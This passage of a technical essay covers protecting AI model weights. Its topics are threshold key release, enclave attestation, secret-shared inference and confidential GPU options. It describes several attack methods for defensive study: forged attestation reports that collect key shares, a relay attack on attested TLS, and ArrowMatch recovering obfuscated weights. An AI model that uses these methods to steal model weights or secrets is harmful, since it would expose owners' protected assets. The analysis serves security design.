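  freshness:      report covers a random number that this
                  server issued in the last 60 seconds
  delivery:       share encrypted to the public key
                  in the report
  record:         release logged, at most 20 a day
```

The daily limit does little to prevent theft, because a thief needs only one successful release. The log is more useful because every recovery of the key takes two servers and leaves records in two clouds. An intruder would have to alter the records in both to hide the recovery.

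Changing the policy should take the same quorum, so that one administrator's password is not enough to obtain the key.

### One enclave holds the key and the weights

At the end of the procedure, the serving machine has the key and uses it to decrypt the weights. An attacker who breaks into that machine gets the model without touching a key server. Vendor diversity protects the key in storage, but the weights in use depend on the security of a single machine's hardware.

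Suppose the serving machines have the same 10% chance of a break as each enclave type in the earlier illustration, and that all breaks are independent. If one enclave type stores the key and another runs the model, the attacker has a 19% chance of breaking at least one. With 2-of-3 storage the chance falls to about 12.5%. Even perfect storage would leave it at 10%, so to get below that, the owner would have to protect the serving machines better or keep the weights divided while the model runs.

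The quorum still stops some realistic thefts. Someone who copies the encrypted file from a backup can't decrypt it, and neither can an employee with access to only one key server. The owner can also shut down two of the servers to stop new machines from obtaining the key, though this doesn't affect machines that already have the weights.

### One forged report obtains every share

The sample policy has a worse problem. All three key servers accept a TDX report for the serving machine, so an attacker who can forge one can send it to each server and receive all three shares, even if the servers' own enclaves are sound and all different.

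Having each server accept reports from a different processor vendor would not solve this. A serving machine has one type of processor and needs two shares, so at least two servers must accept that vendor's reports, and anyone who can forge those reports can collect both shares. The same holds for any number of required shares. Requiring a GPU report helps less than it might seem, since TEE.fail satisfied that check with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer.

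Contrast, software from Edgeless Systems for running containers in enclaves, had a flaw of this kind. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), Contrast accepted any valid report with the expected firmware and software, whichever machine had produced it. An attacker who could intercept network traffic and extract secrets from any one enclave machine could impersonate a workload or the Coordinator that checks workloads.

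A key server therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the processor's vendor alone.

### Evidence from the cloud's security chip

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records measurements of the software as the machine starts and signs them with its own key. A cloud provider can certify the TPMs in its data centres, which gives a verifier a second root of trust. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses this second root in a design called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA).

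Asking for both reports is not enough, because a dishonest operator could run the enclave in a garage and forward the TPM requests to a machine in a real data centre. DCEA ties the two reports together in its stricter version, for customers who rent a whole server:

1. As the server starts, the processor measures the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip, and records the results in the physical TPM.
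2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved software. The physical TPM signs a statement identifying that key.
3. The enclave puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks both chains of certificates, the hash and a fresh random number. It also compares the startup measurements that appear in both reports.

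The measurements alone could not identify the server, since two servers running the same software produce the same values. The provider's certificate identifies the TPM, and the other checks show that the enclave runs on the same server as that TPM. On ordinary rented virtual machines, the provider controls the virtual TPM, so the evidence depends more on the provider's honesty.

Rezabek and colleagues put the total time at roughly 0.6 seconds, which is negligible for a machine that takes minutes to load a model. Availability is a bigger obstacle, because only Google offered what both versions need in their survey of TDX services. Azure supported only the version for virtual machines, and AWS had no TDX machines. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurements that the comparison requires.

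The DCEA paper proves that the design resists a malicious host, assuming that nobody can forge the enclave's report. TEE.fail broke that assumption. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could rent a genuine machine in the approved cloud, take its TPM evidence and forge a matching enclave report. Whether this would work depends on what else links the TPM evidence to the enclave report. The design also relies on the provider not to tamper with its own servers, so it keeps out someone running a machine in a garage but not the provider's staff.

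### Lists of approved machines

A simpler remedy is the list of approved processors that the TEE.fail team suggested. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the organisation that manages the machines signs a certificate for each processor's identifier. The key server checks the attestation as usual, then compares the attested identifier with the one in the certificate. This comparison adds about 5 milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm, although the Arm test used an emulator. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate immediately, without waiting for the chip's vendor to revoke anything.

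AMD can give a registered cloud provider's machines a signing key that identifies the provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign for its machines, but they only cover SGX and TDX.

The Proof of Cloud group, which several blockchain companies joined after the 2025 attacks, instead keeps a shared list, which Sakurai describes as a signed registry linking processors to locations. Members can inspect a server in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition.

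Critics object that users know nothing about the servers on such a list or how carefully anyone checked them. One critic reports that a participant in a public discussion was surprised to find the hardware in his garage on the list. If that is true, the registry had failed at its only purpose. The same critic argues that identifiers prove nothing, since an attacker can copy one from a legitimate machine.

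Sakurai has a good answer to the last point. Intel's certificate ties each attestation key to its chip's identifier, so copying the identifier works only against a verifier that reads it without checking the certificate. But this defence depends on the vendor. If a government forced Intel to certify a false key under an approved processor's identifier, the list of approved processors would not help, but evidence from the cloud's TPM might.

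A list can also go out of date. Flashbots points out that a dishonest data centre operator could remove an approved machine from the building, and the machine would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or someone updated the inventory. Short-lived endorsements would reduce this risk. A more basic problem is that cloud customers rarely know which processors the provider will assign them. Rezabek and colleagues expect the main challenge to be persuading providers to publish such information.

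Since the two remedies fail in different ways, the sample policy could add a different requirement at each server:

- Server A requires TPM evidence that the cloud provider has certified.
- Server B requires the processor to be on the owner's signed list.
- Server C waits until two employees have approved the machine.

A legitimate machine can meet all three requirements. An attacker with a forged report must now get past at least two of them, so the quorum applies to the evidence as well as the stored shares. Enforcing all three at every server would be stricter, but a fault in the provider's certificate service would then stop all new machines from starting.

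### Relay attacks on attested TLS

Even a genuine report from an approved machine doesn't guarantee that the key server is connected to that machine. Many systems combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. In "attested TLS", the machine presents its attestation report during the handshake, while the two sides are agreeing on encryption keys. Sardar's team found attacks that break the link between the report and the connection, so a genuine report from one machine can arrive over a connection to another.

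Suppose the evidence covers a random number from the client and the enclave's TLS public key, and the attacker has obtained the matching private key. The attack then has four steps:

1. The client tries to reach the enclave but connects to the attacker, and sends its random number.
2. The attacker forwards the number to the real enclave, which returns genuine evidence.
3. The attacker passes this evidence to the client and uses the private key to sign its own handshake.
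4. The client finds that everything is valid and sends its secret over a connection that the attacker can read.

If the evidence covers only the random number, the attacker doesn't even need the private key. According to *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI used this weaker arrangement. A later Meta specification added the server's public key.

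*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tests the seven methods in ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. It defines three levels of protection. At the first, the evidence is tied to the secret that the two sides first agree on; at the second, to the keys that encrypt the handshake; and at the third, to the keys that encrypt the data afterwards. In the tests, four of the seven methods reached no level and three reached only the first. The paper's own improved method reached the second. Only the third level protects a client's secret, and it may be impossible to reach during the handshake, because the data keys depend on messages that the two sides have not finished exchanging.

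They recommend attesting after the handshake, when the evidence can include a value derived from the final keys. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the enclave, with different keys, so the values would not match. Privasys, one of the affected developers, switched to this method in September 2026. That month, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

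CVE-2026-33697 records the flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential data. The flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both Intel and AMD, and NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* listed no patch when the record appeared in March 2026. The flaw's severity score was 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. Sardar and colleagues conclude from such scores that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing.

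The comparison is somewhat misleading. According to NVD, the attacker must first extract the TLS private key, for example through physical access or a side channel, so the relay often builds on one of the lower-scored attacks. But an attacker might instead be able to guess the key. Sardar and colleagues mention a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. Software that relied on those numbers might generate a predictable key.

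Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw affects one way of binding evidence to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, and recommends the company's approach of attesting a machine before sending it secrets.

For key release, this advice is sound if the key server encrypts the share to a key that the enclave has just generated, as in step 6 of the design above. Someone who relays the connection then receives only an encrypted share. To read it, the attacker would need the enclave's private key, which the enclave can erase within seconds of receiving the shares. A design that sends the plain share through an attested TLS connection, and uses the same TLS key for months, gives the attacker far more time to obtain the key.

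Two other proposals protect the connection itself. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to attest that the server's contribution to each connection's keys originated inside the enclave, and to block outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. Existing applications need no changes. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) proposes using SVSM, a small protected layer inside an AMD virtual machine. The ordinary operating system cannot access this layer.

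The owner faces the same danger when first depositing the shares. If an attacker relays the connections to two key servers and reads what the owner sends, the attacker has the model's key before any serving machine requests it. The owner should therefore encrypt these shares too, each to a fresh key from the receiving key server's enclave, and send them over separate networks so that one intruder can't intercept them all.

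## Running a model on secret-shared weights

Under threshold key release, an attacker who breaks the serving machine gets the whole model. With secure multi-party computation, no machine has to hold the complete weights. The owner splits every weight into shares, one for each enclave, and the enclaves compute every answer together. An attacker who reads one enclave's memory finds only random numbers.

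The difficulty is speed. A strong system from 2026 takes more than three minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

### Multiplying numbers that nobody knows

The simplest scheme for two parties is additive sharing, in which the two shares add up to the secret. In arithmetic modulo 11, the weight 7 could be split into 3 and 4. As with Shamir's shares, the parties can add two secrets without exchanging messages.

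Multiplication takes some preparation. In the standard method, which *SecureRouter* (2026) outlines, a "dealer" picks two random numbers a and b in advance, computes their product c, and gives each party a share of all three. Suppose the parties want to multiply the weight w = 7 by the input x = 5:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Total modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| x | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| a | 4 | 2 | 6 |
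| b | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The parties tell each other enough to work out w - a = 1 and x - b = 3. This gives away nothing about w or x, because neither party knows a or b. They then use the identity

w·x = c + (w - a)·b + (x - b)·a + (w - a)·(x - b)

All arithmetic here is modulo 11. Party 1 calculates 5 + 1·10 + 3·4 + 1·3 = 30, which reduces to 8. Party 2 leaves out the last term, because it should be counted only once, and gets 7 + 1·3 + 3·2 = 16, which reduces to 5. The two shares add up to 13, which reduces to 2, as does the product 7·5 = 35.

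The parties can do millions of multiplications in the same exchange of messages, or round, as long as none depends on another's result. A whole matrix multiplication therefore takes one round. But the dealer has to supply new random numbers for each calculation. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) points out that if two secrets had the same mask, anyone could subtract one masked value from the other and learn the difference between the secrets.

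### One layer on shares

Llama2-7B, a model from Meta, consists of 32 similar layers. Each takes a long list of numbers for every token and changes it as follows:

1. *Normalisation* divides the numbers by the square root of their average square, d. The parties can square the numbers in one round and add them for free, but they can't take a square root directly. They start with a guess y for 1/√d and improve it with the formula y·(3 - d·y²)/2. If d is 4 and the first guess is 0.4, this gives 0.472 and then 0.498, close to the correct 0.5. Each improvement takes several multiplications, and some have to wait for others.
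2. *Attention scores* measure how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. The parties multiply the numbers by weight matrices and then multiply some of the results by one another, which takes two rounds.
3. *Softmax* turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. It first subtracts the largest score from all of them to keep the numbers manageable, then takes exponentials and divides by their total. Finding the largest score is awkward because a share doesn't show whether the secret is large or small. The parties have to compare the hidden numbers through a separate protocol, which usually works on their individual bits and takes several rounds.
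4. *Combining the tokens* takes two more matrix multiplications. The parties then add the result to the layer's original input, for free.
5. *The feed-forward part* normalises again, multiplies by more weights and applies an activation function. In Llama2 this is SiLU, which divides x by 1 + e^(-x) and so needs another exponential and another division. One more matrix multiplication and one more addition complete the layer.

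On an ordinary GPU, matrix multiplication takes most of the time. But when the data is encrypted or secret-shared, softmax, activation and normalisation usually take the most time, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems. Most of the research has therefore gone into speeding up these three steps.

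### SOAL, a system from 2026

*Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) presents SOAL, which speeds up all three. SOAL has a trusted dealer and two semi-honest parties, meaning they follow the protocol but may try to learn from the messages they see. In the paper, the parties are the user and the company that owns the model. Two enclaves could do the same calculation with shares from an owner who then takes no further part.

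Zhao and Fang noticed that a few tokens, such as full stops and line breaks, produce numbers far outside the usual range. A protocol has to cover these extremes, so it needs more steps for every number. SOAL places such tokens in front of each prompt, which confines the extremes to positions whose results the model's owner can compute in advance. Normalisation then needs to refine its first guess twice instead of eleven times.

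Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the result of softmax, so SOAL subtracts the largest of four scores from positions where the maximum is likely to be, instead of searching the whole row. More than 90% of the time, the true maximum is one of these four.

They ran Llama2-7B on two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, connected at 10 gigabytes per second, and compared SOAL with CrypTen, the existing software they built on. Producing one token after a 512-token prompt had these costs:

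| Part of the model | CrypTen, time | SOAL, time | CrypTen, data sent | SOAL, data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 200 s | 27 s | 375 GB | 32 GB |
| Activation | 87 s | 37 s | 169 GB | 67 GB |
| Normalisation | 28 s | 15 s | 12 GB | 16 GB |
| Everything else | 114 s | 115 s | 146 GB | 146 GB |
| Total | 429 s | 194 s | 702 GB | 261 GB |

The model's predictions barely suffered. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.55 to 5.58 on one standard test.

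Making softmax even faster would not help much, because most of the remaining overhead is in "everything else", which is largely matrix multiplication. CrypTen stores each number in 8 bytes. If the two parties send each other masked copies of all 6.7 billion weights, they transfer about 108 GB, which would explain most of the 146 GB. A system could send the masked weights once and reuse them, because reusing w - a reveals nothing new as long as each input x gets a fresh mask.

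Later tokens take less work because the parties can keep their shares of earlier results. In *MPCache*, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this stage on a 7-billion-parameter model with three semi-honest parties on a local network. Each token took 75.5 seconds when the parties used all earlier results, and between 36 and 58 seconds when they skipped those that seemed unimportant. Skipping results did little harm on most tasks, but the score on one retrieval test fell from 32.5 to 19.8 with the smallest cache. Even at 36 seconds per token, a 700-token answer (roughly 500 words) would take seven hours.

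### Larger models

*PUMA* (2023) reported running LLaMA-7B in five minutes. It splits each secret into three numbers that add up to it and gives each of three parties two of them, so one party alone learns nothing, but any two could recover the secret. Its conclusion anticipated inference in seconds. Three years later, SOAL still takes minutes to run 7-billion-parameter models, though with a much longer prompt.

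The progress is hard to measure more precisely. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems had directly comparable published results. Some papers leave out the preparation, for example, and others divide the time among many requests. The largest conventional model that anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record SIGMA set in 2024.

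For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project about 27 minutes per token with PUMA's method. SIGMA's method would take about two minutes, plus 1.4 terabytes of one-time keys from a dealer for each calculation. Without protection, such a model takes tens of milliseconds per token. The figures for PUMA and SIGMA are extrapolated to five times the largest size tested, but even a tenfold error would not close the gap.

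Faster systems exist for models whose weights are public. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and can run Llama 2-70B. It hides the user's prompts from two servers, but both servers have the weights, so it does not help an owner who wants to keep the model secret.

### The effect of distance

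Every round has to wait for messages to arrive. As an illustration, take 32 layers, 100 rounds per layer and 10 milliseconds per round, which is plausible for data centres a few hundred kilometres apart:

32 · 100 · 0.01 seconds = 32 seconds per token

This wait excludes computation time, and faster chips can't reduce it. It would be only 0.3 seconds inside one data centre, at 0.1 milliseconds per round, but more than two minutes at 40 milliseconds per round.

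Zhao and Fang report times and data volumes in their main results, but not the number of rounds. Their published algorithms imply at least 40 rounds per layer, counting only the steps that must wait for one another and treating each comparison and table lookup as one round. With 40 rounds instead of 100, the wait at 10 milliseconds per round is about 13 seconds. The true figure is higher because comparisons take several rounds.

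For SOAL, the amount of data is a bigger problem than the delay. Sending the 261 GB needed for the first token takes up to 26 seconds at the speed of the test setup, but up to three and a half minutes over a 10-gigabit connection between clouds. Cloud providers also charge for outgoing data, so at an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte, this transfer would cost about $13.

*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tackles both problems. Its protocol uses a fixed number of rounds for each non-linear operation, however complicated, and the total data grows only in proportion to the number of parties. The paper reports that the protocol slows down little over long distances and suggests it for models spread across regions. An operator can also shorten the wait by using different cloud providers' data centres in the same city, although one government could then gain access to them all.

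### Putting the parties in enclaves

Multi-party computation normally depends on the operators not colluding. If two cloud providers pooled their shares, by choice or under a court order, they could reconstruct the weights. If each provider computes inside an enclave from a different vendor, they would have to break both enclaves before they could pool the shares, and an attacker who can break only one vendor's enclave would still lack the other share.

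Enclaves might also allow more efficient protocols. SOAL is secure only if both parties follow the rules, and attestation gives the owner a reason to expect that they will. A third enclave could act as the dealer, in place of the trusted organisation that such protocols otherwise need.

The enclaves would probably add little to the running time. In TeeDAO's tests, they slowed most small multi-party programs by less than 10%. *SpliTEE* (2026) measured inference without shares and found a small Llama model 13 times slower on a CPU than on a GPU, and 14 times slower on a CPU with Intel TDX, so nearly all the slowdown came from running on a CPU instead of a GPU. Neither experiment covered a language model on shares. The A100 GPUs in Zhao and Fang's test predate NVIDIA's confidential computing.

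The dealer needs as much protection as the parties. It holds the random number a, which alone reveals nothing about the model, but each party holds w - a, and adding the two gives w. An attacker therefore needs to compromise two of the three enclaves, and any two are enough. If the dealer runs on a third vendor's hardware, the risk of theft is the same as in a 2-of-3 scheme. But the service stops if any of the three enclaves fails, so an interruption is as likely as the loss of a secret in a 3-of-3 scheme. The owner can avoid losing the model by keeping an encrypted copy elsewhere.

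The weights are split because an enclave may fail, yet the calculation still relies on the enclaves to follow the rules. If an attacker only reads one enclave's memory, the other share still protects the weights. But an attacker who controls the enclave can also make it break the rules. For example, it could add a chosen error to an intermediate value without the other party noticing. The model's answers would then change in ways that depend on the weights, and over many requests the attacker might learn far more than one share should reveal.

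Protocols with malicious security can withstand a party that cheats in this way. They used to be much slower than semi-honest ones, but *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-party version that is about as fast as leading semi-honest systems, or faster, not counting preparation time. The tests used BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than Llama2-7B. SMASH is also secure against cheating parties. An owner worried about broken enclaves should choose a protocol of this kind and treat attestation as an extra safeguard.

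### Comparison with threshold key release

| | Threshold key release | Secret-shared inference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights during use | complete on each serving machine | never complete on any machine |
| Time | tens of milliseconds per token for a 70B model, plus enclave overhead | 194 seconds for the first token of a 7B model |
| Data sent between parties | 32-byte shares and attestation evidence, at start-up only | 261 GB for the first token |
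| Hardware for one copy of the model | one confidential GPU server, plus small key servers | two GPU servers and a dealer |
| Failure of one party | the other two key servers can still start new machines | no answers until it is back |

The time for key release assumes that confidential GPUs are nearly as fast as ordinary ones. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA's H200 and found that the overhead was high for short inputs and small batches of requests, but shrank as inputs or batches grew. A busy service can therefore keep the overhead low by processing requests in large batches.

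Shares also take up more memory than the weights. CrypTen uses 8-byte numbers, so each party would need 560 GB for its share of a 70-billion-parameter model, four times the size of the weights.

Only key release is fast enough for a chatbot. Secret-shared inference could suit a small, valuable model that gives short answers and can take its time, such as one that scores a few hundred loan applications overnight. Even then, the two parties' GPUs should not share a flaw, because one exploit could reveal both shares.

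### Protecting only part of the model

Many designs accept weaker protection to run faster. Early ones kept a few sensitive layers in an enclave and ran the rest on an ordinary GPU. *SecureInfer* (2025) divides the work between an SGX enclave and a GPU. It produces 8.4 tokens per second and takes about twice as long as the GPU alone.

Other designs scramble the weights they leave outside the enclave. The enclave might shuffle the columns of each weight matrix and multiply each column by a secret number. The GPU multiplies with the scrambled weights, and the enclave corrects the result. Only the column order and the multipliers, a small amount of data, need protection, but several attacks have recovered the weights without them.

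The ArrowMatch attack works because many companies start from a public model and train it a little further. Suppose a column of the public model is (3, 4) and further training changes it to (3.1, 3.9). Multiplying the new column by a secret 5 gives (15.5, 19.5), which still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4). Real columns have thousands of entries, so the attacker can match each scrambled column to its public original with little risk of error.

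A defence called ArrowCloak then added a shared secret vector to the columns to change their directions. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke it that August by using the regular pattern that the shared vector leaves in the matrix. A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presented a systematic attack on a family of these schemes and proposed two new kinds of scrambling meant to stop it. ArrowMatch would not work on a model that a company had trained from scratch and never released, because the attacker would have nothing to compare it with. But few of these schemes have a proof that no other attack exists.

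Some designs also hide the inputs by adding random noise before sending them to the GPU. To remove the noise afterwards, the enclave needs the product of the noise and the weights, which takes as much computation as the multiplication it sent to the GPU. Some systems therefore prepare a limited supply of noise in advance, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attacks this approach. Reusing noise is dangerous for the same reason as reusing a mask in multi-party computation.

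Shuffling can speed up multi-party computation too. In *PermLLM* (2024), two parties put the numbers in a secret random order for the non-linear steps instead of keeping them fully shared. According to its title, this gives answers "within 3 seconds" over a long-distance network. In *Cascade*, Ritual's researchers describe breaking PermLLM and two similar schemes by recovering users' prompts from the shuffled numbers. Das and colleagues also mention a 2026 attack that recovers weights despite shuffling.

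Scrambling also leaves the owner dependent on one vendor, because the secret that unlocks the weights sits in a single enclave and one exploit is enough to get it. The owner could instead secret-share a few layers between two vendors' enclaves and run the others normally. In the earlier illustration, sharing 2 of the 32 layers would cut the wait from 32 seconds per token to 2. But anyone who broke into the machine with the other 30 layers would have most of the model, and could probably train replacements for the missing two at a small fraction of the original training cost.

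## The shortage of vendors for confidential GPUs

Inference on secret-shared weights is so slow that a company with a large model has to decrypt it on the machines that run it. The company may want two unrelated confidential-computing platforms so that it can keep serving the model if one fails. As of December 2026, it has a choice of host processors, but NVIDIA is the only vendor whose confidential GPUs both Google and Microsoft list for rent. AMD launched a competing GPU in the summer of 2026, and the AI chips that Google and Amazon design have no comparable enclave.

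### What the company can buy

NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of GPUs. They differ in how they protect the links between GPUs, which matters because a large model runs across several GPUs. On an eight-GPU Hopper server, Protected PCIe mode puts all the GPUs and their switches into one confidential virtual machine but, for speed, leaves the links between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts the links among up to eight GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors, encrypts every connection between them, according to VentureBeat.

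AMD says its new GPU, the MI455X, has its own enclave and root of trust, with optional encryption between up to 72 GPUs. AMD's white paper describes these features in only a few sentences and doesn't mention an attestation service or a cloud that offers them.

| Accelerator | Host processor | Protection between accelerators | Where to rent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200) | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | up to 8 in one enclave, links unencrypted | single H100s on Google and Azure |
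| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | up to 8, links encrypted | not on Google's or Azure's public lists |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | AMD SEV on Google | single GPU only | Google |
| NVIDIA Rubin (NVL72) | NVIDIA Vera | 72, links encrypted | not on Google's or Azure's public lists |
| AMD MI455X | AMD EPYC 9006 | up to 72, encryption optional | no cloud named |
| Google TPU | no confidential option | none | not applicable |
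| AWS Trainium | AWS Nitro | AWS's own isolation | AWS |

Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out attaching a TPU, Google's own AI chip, to a confidential virtual machine. In May 2024, Google DeepMind listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" under the highest security level of its safety framework. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, reports that a Google representative said in October 2025 that more demand might get confidential TPUs onto the roadmap. Intel supplies host processors for NVIDIA's GPUs, but neither Google nor Microsoft lists a confidential machine with an Intel accelerator.

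In September 2025, AWS introduced instance attestation, which proves which software a rented machine is running and can make the release of a key depend on the result (AWS, 2025). *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a company talk, says that it also covers machines with GPUs and AI accelerators. The evidence concerns software, drivers and the boot process, and the customer relies on AWS's assurance that its operators cannot reach data sent to an accelerator. AWS's Trainium accelerator is independent of NVIDIA, but AWS designs the chip, signs the attestation and owns the data center.

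On the other two clouds, each confidential machine has only one GPU, which limits the size of the model it can run. Google Cloud has offered a machine with one H100 and Intel TDX since July 2025, and one with a single RTX PRO 6000 since August 2026. It does not let customers join either kind into clusters. Microsoft's confidential machine has one H100 with 94 GB of memory. None of these GPUs has more than 96 GB, so the 140 GB model from the key-release example doesn't fit. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would shrink the model to 70 GB, leaving 10 to 26 GB for users' conversations and everything else.

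Customers also have to trust Google more on the RTX PRO 6000 machine than on the one with the H100. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists it with AMD's older SEV, which lacks the isolation from the hypervisor and the attestation by the guest that AMD added with SEV-SNP.

For a large model, the company will probably have to buy eight-GPU servers or negotiate with a provider, as Apple did with Google. Apple's Private Cloud Compute now also runs on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX and Blackwell GPUs, a combination that is not on Google's public list. A company with its own dedicated servers can use what NVIDIA calls confidential bare metal. This keeps out the owner of the building, but NVIDIA notes that the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted", so it does not protect the weights from the company's own staff.

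Arm's CCA is not yet a practical alternative for the host. All the confidential machines on Google's list have Intel or AMD processors. NVIDIA's Vera is compatible with Arm software and has its own confidential computing, which makes the rack-wide enclave possible, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. NVIDIA's product page does not identify that protection as CCA.

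### Joining two attestation reports

The GPU's protection "cannot operate independently" of the host's, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), so a client has to check two chips from two vendors and make sure that they belong together.

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports how a security firm did this on Google's early H100 machines. Intel's verification service was meant to check both chips at once, but that function did not work on Google's cloud at the time. The testers joined the reports themselves:

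1. The client sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a key pair and a certificate, and puts the random number and the certificate's hash into its TDX report.
2. The client checks the report against Intel's root certificate and compares the measurements, the random number and the hash with what it expects.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end is using the same certificate.
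4. The virtual machine generates a second random number, checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, and obtains an attestation token for it.
5. The client validates the token with NVIDIA's service, applies its own policy and sends the workload.

In step 4, the virtual machine chooses the random number for the GPU, so the client depends on that machine's software to ask the right GPU for a fresh report. The client trusts the software because Intel's chip measured it. If an attacker can forge the TDX report, the second check adds little protection. TEE.fail exploited this by using a report from a GPU elsewhere.

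The GPU's report also omits the driver, the program on the host that controls the GPU, though it covers the firmware that the driver loads. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the CPU and the GPU, so the client has to check the driver through the CPU's measurements. Updates are delicate too, since a driver newer than the one NVIDIA specified crashed the test machine.

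Vendors have since tied the GPU more closely to its host's CPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that verifies the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements as one bundle. With AMD's Trusted I/O, a virtual machine retrieves a device's identity and configuration through the processor before admitting the device to its trust boundary. This makes it harder to substitute another GPU on a genuine host, but an attacker with a stolen CPU attestation key could still forge an attestation for a host that doesn't exist.

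### The cost in speed

Confidential mode slows a GPU mainly when work or data passes between it and the host, because the GPU and the host's CPU encrypt that traffic. A model's weights cross once, when they are loaded, and then stay in the GPU's memory.

The best figures for a large model come from NVIDIA, which has an interest in low ones. It ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on B300 GPUs with an Intel TDX host. The weights alone take up about 397 GB, more than one B300 holds, so the test must have used several GPUs, though NVIDIA doesn't give the number. The loss of throughput per GPU depended on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the input:

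| Requests at once | Loss with 1,024-token inputs | Loss with 8,192-token inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of its fourteen settings reached that level. The average loss was 3.9%. In the worst case, a company would need about 108 GPUs to do the work of 100, which is a small overhead compared with that of secret-shared inference. NVIDIA also measured the delay before the first token but left the result out of its table.

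The independent evidence is weaker because *EnclaveX* tested a much smaller model. *EnclaveX* found that overhead shrank with larger batches, but in NVIDIA's test with short inputs, the performance loss grew as requests increased from 4 to 128. A company should therefore measure its own workload before deciding how much hardware to order.

### A chain of vendors

When an Intel host is paired with an NVIDIA GPU, an attacker can get the weights by breaking either chip, whereas splitting a secret between the two vendors would require breaking both. The host usually handles the decrypted weights while loading them, and an attacker who controls it can also give the GPU malicious instructions. The GPU holds the weights in memory for as long as the model runs, and elsiejang1 points out that the H100 protects this memory with access controls rather than encryption.

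Adding a second platform lengthens the chain if both platforms hold the whole model. To see by how much, suppose again that each vendor has a 10% chance of a break, independent of the others, and that a break exposes everything running on that vendor's chips. One platform with an Intel host and NVIDIA GPUs then has a 19% chance of losing the weights. For two platforms, the chances are:

| The two platforms | Full copy on each | Weights split between them |
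|---|---|---|
| Intel host with NVIDIA GPU; AMD host with NVIDIA GPU | 27.1% | 10.9% |
| Intel host with NVIDIA GPU; AMD host with AMD GPU | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| NVIDIA host with NVIDIA GPU; AMD host with AMD GPU | 19% | 1% |

The last column requires secret-shared inference, so only the middle column is available for a chatbot today. A second platform can keep the service running, but it doesn't reduce the risk of the weights being stolen and usually increases it.

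The table makes single-vendor platforms look better than they are, because it treats a vendor's CPU and GPU as one product that fails as a whole, when they are separate chips with separate flaws. An all-NVIDIA rack does remove Intel and AMD from the companies that a government could compel or a thief could steal a signing key from, but NVIDIA alone could then defeat both halves of the attestation.

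The choice of host CPU also determines whether the platforms are unrelated. NVIDIA GPUs on AMD hosts depend on AMD's security processor and signing keys, as an MI455X system does. A company that wants AMD's GPUs as its second platform should therefore run its NVIDIA GPUs on Intel or Vera hosts.

### Porting the model

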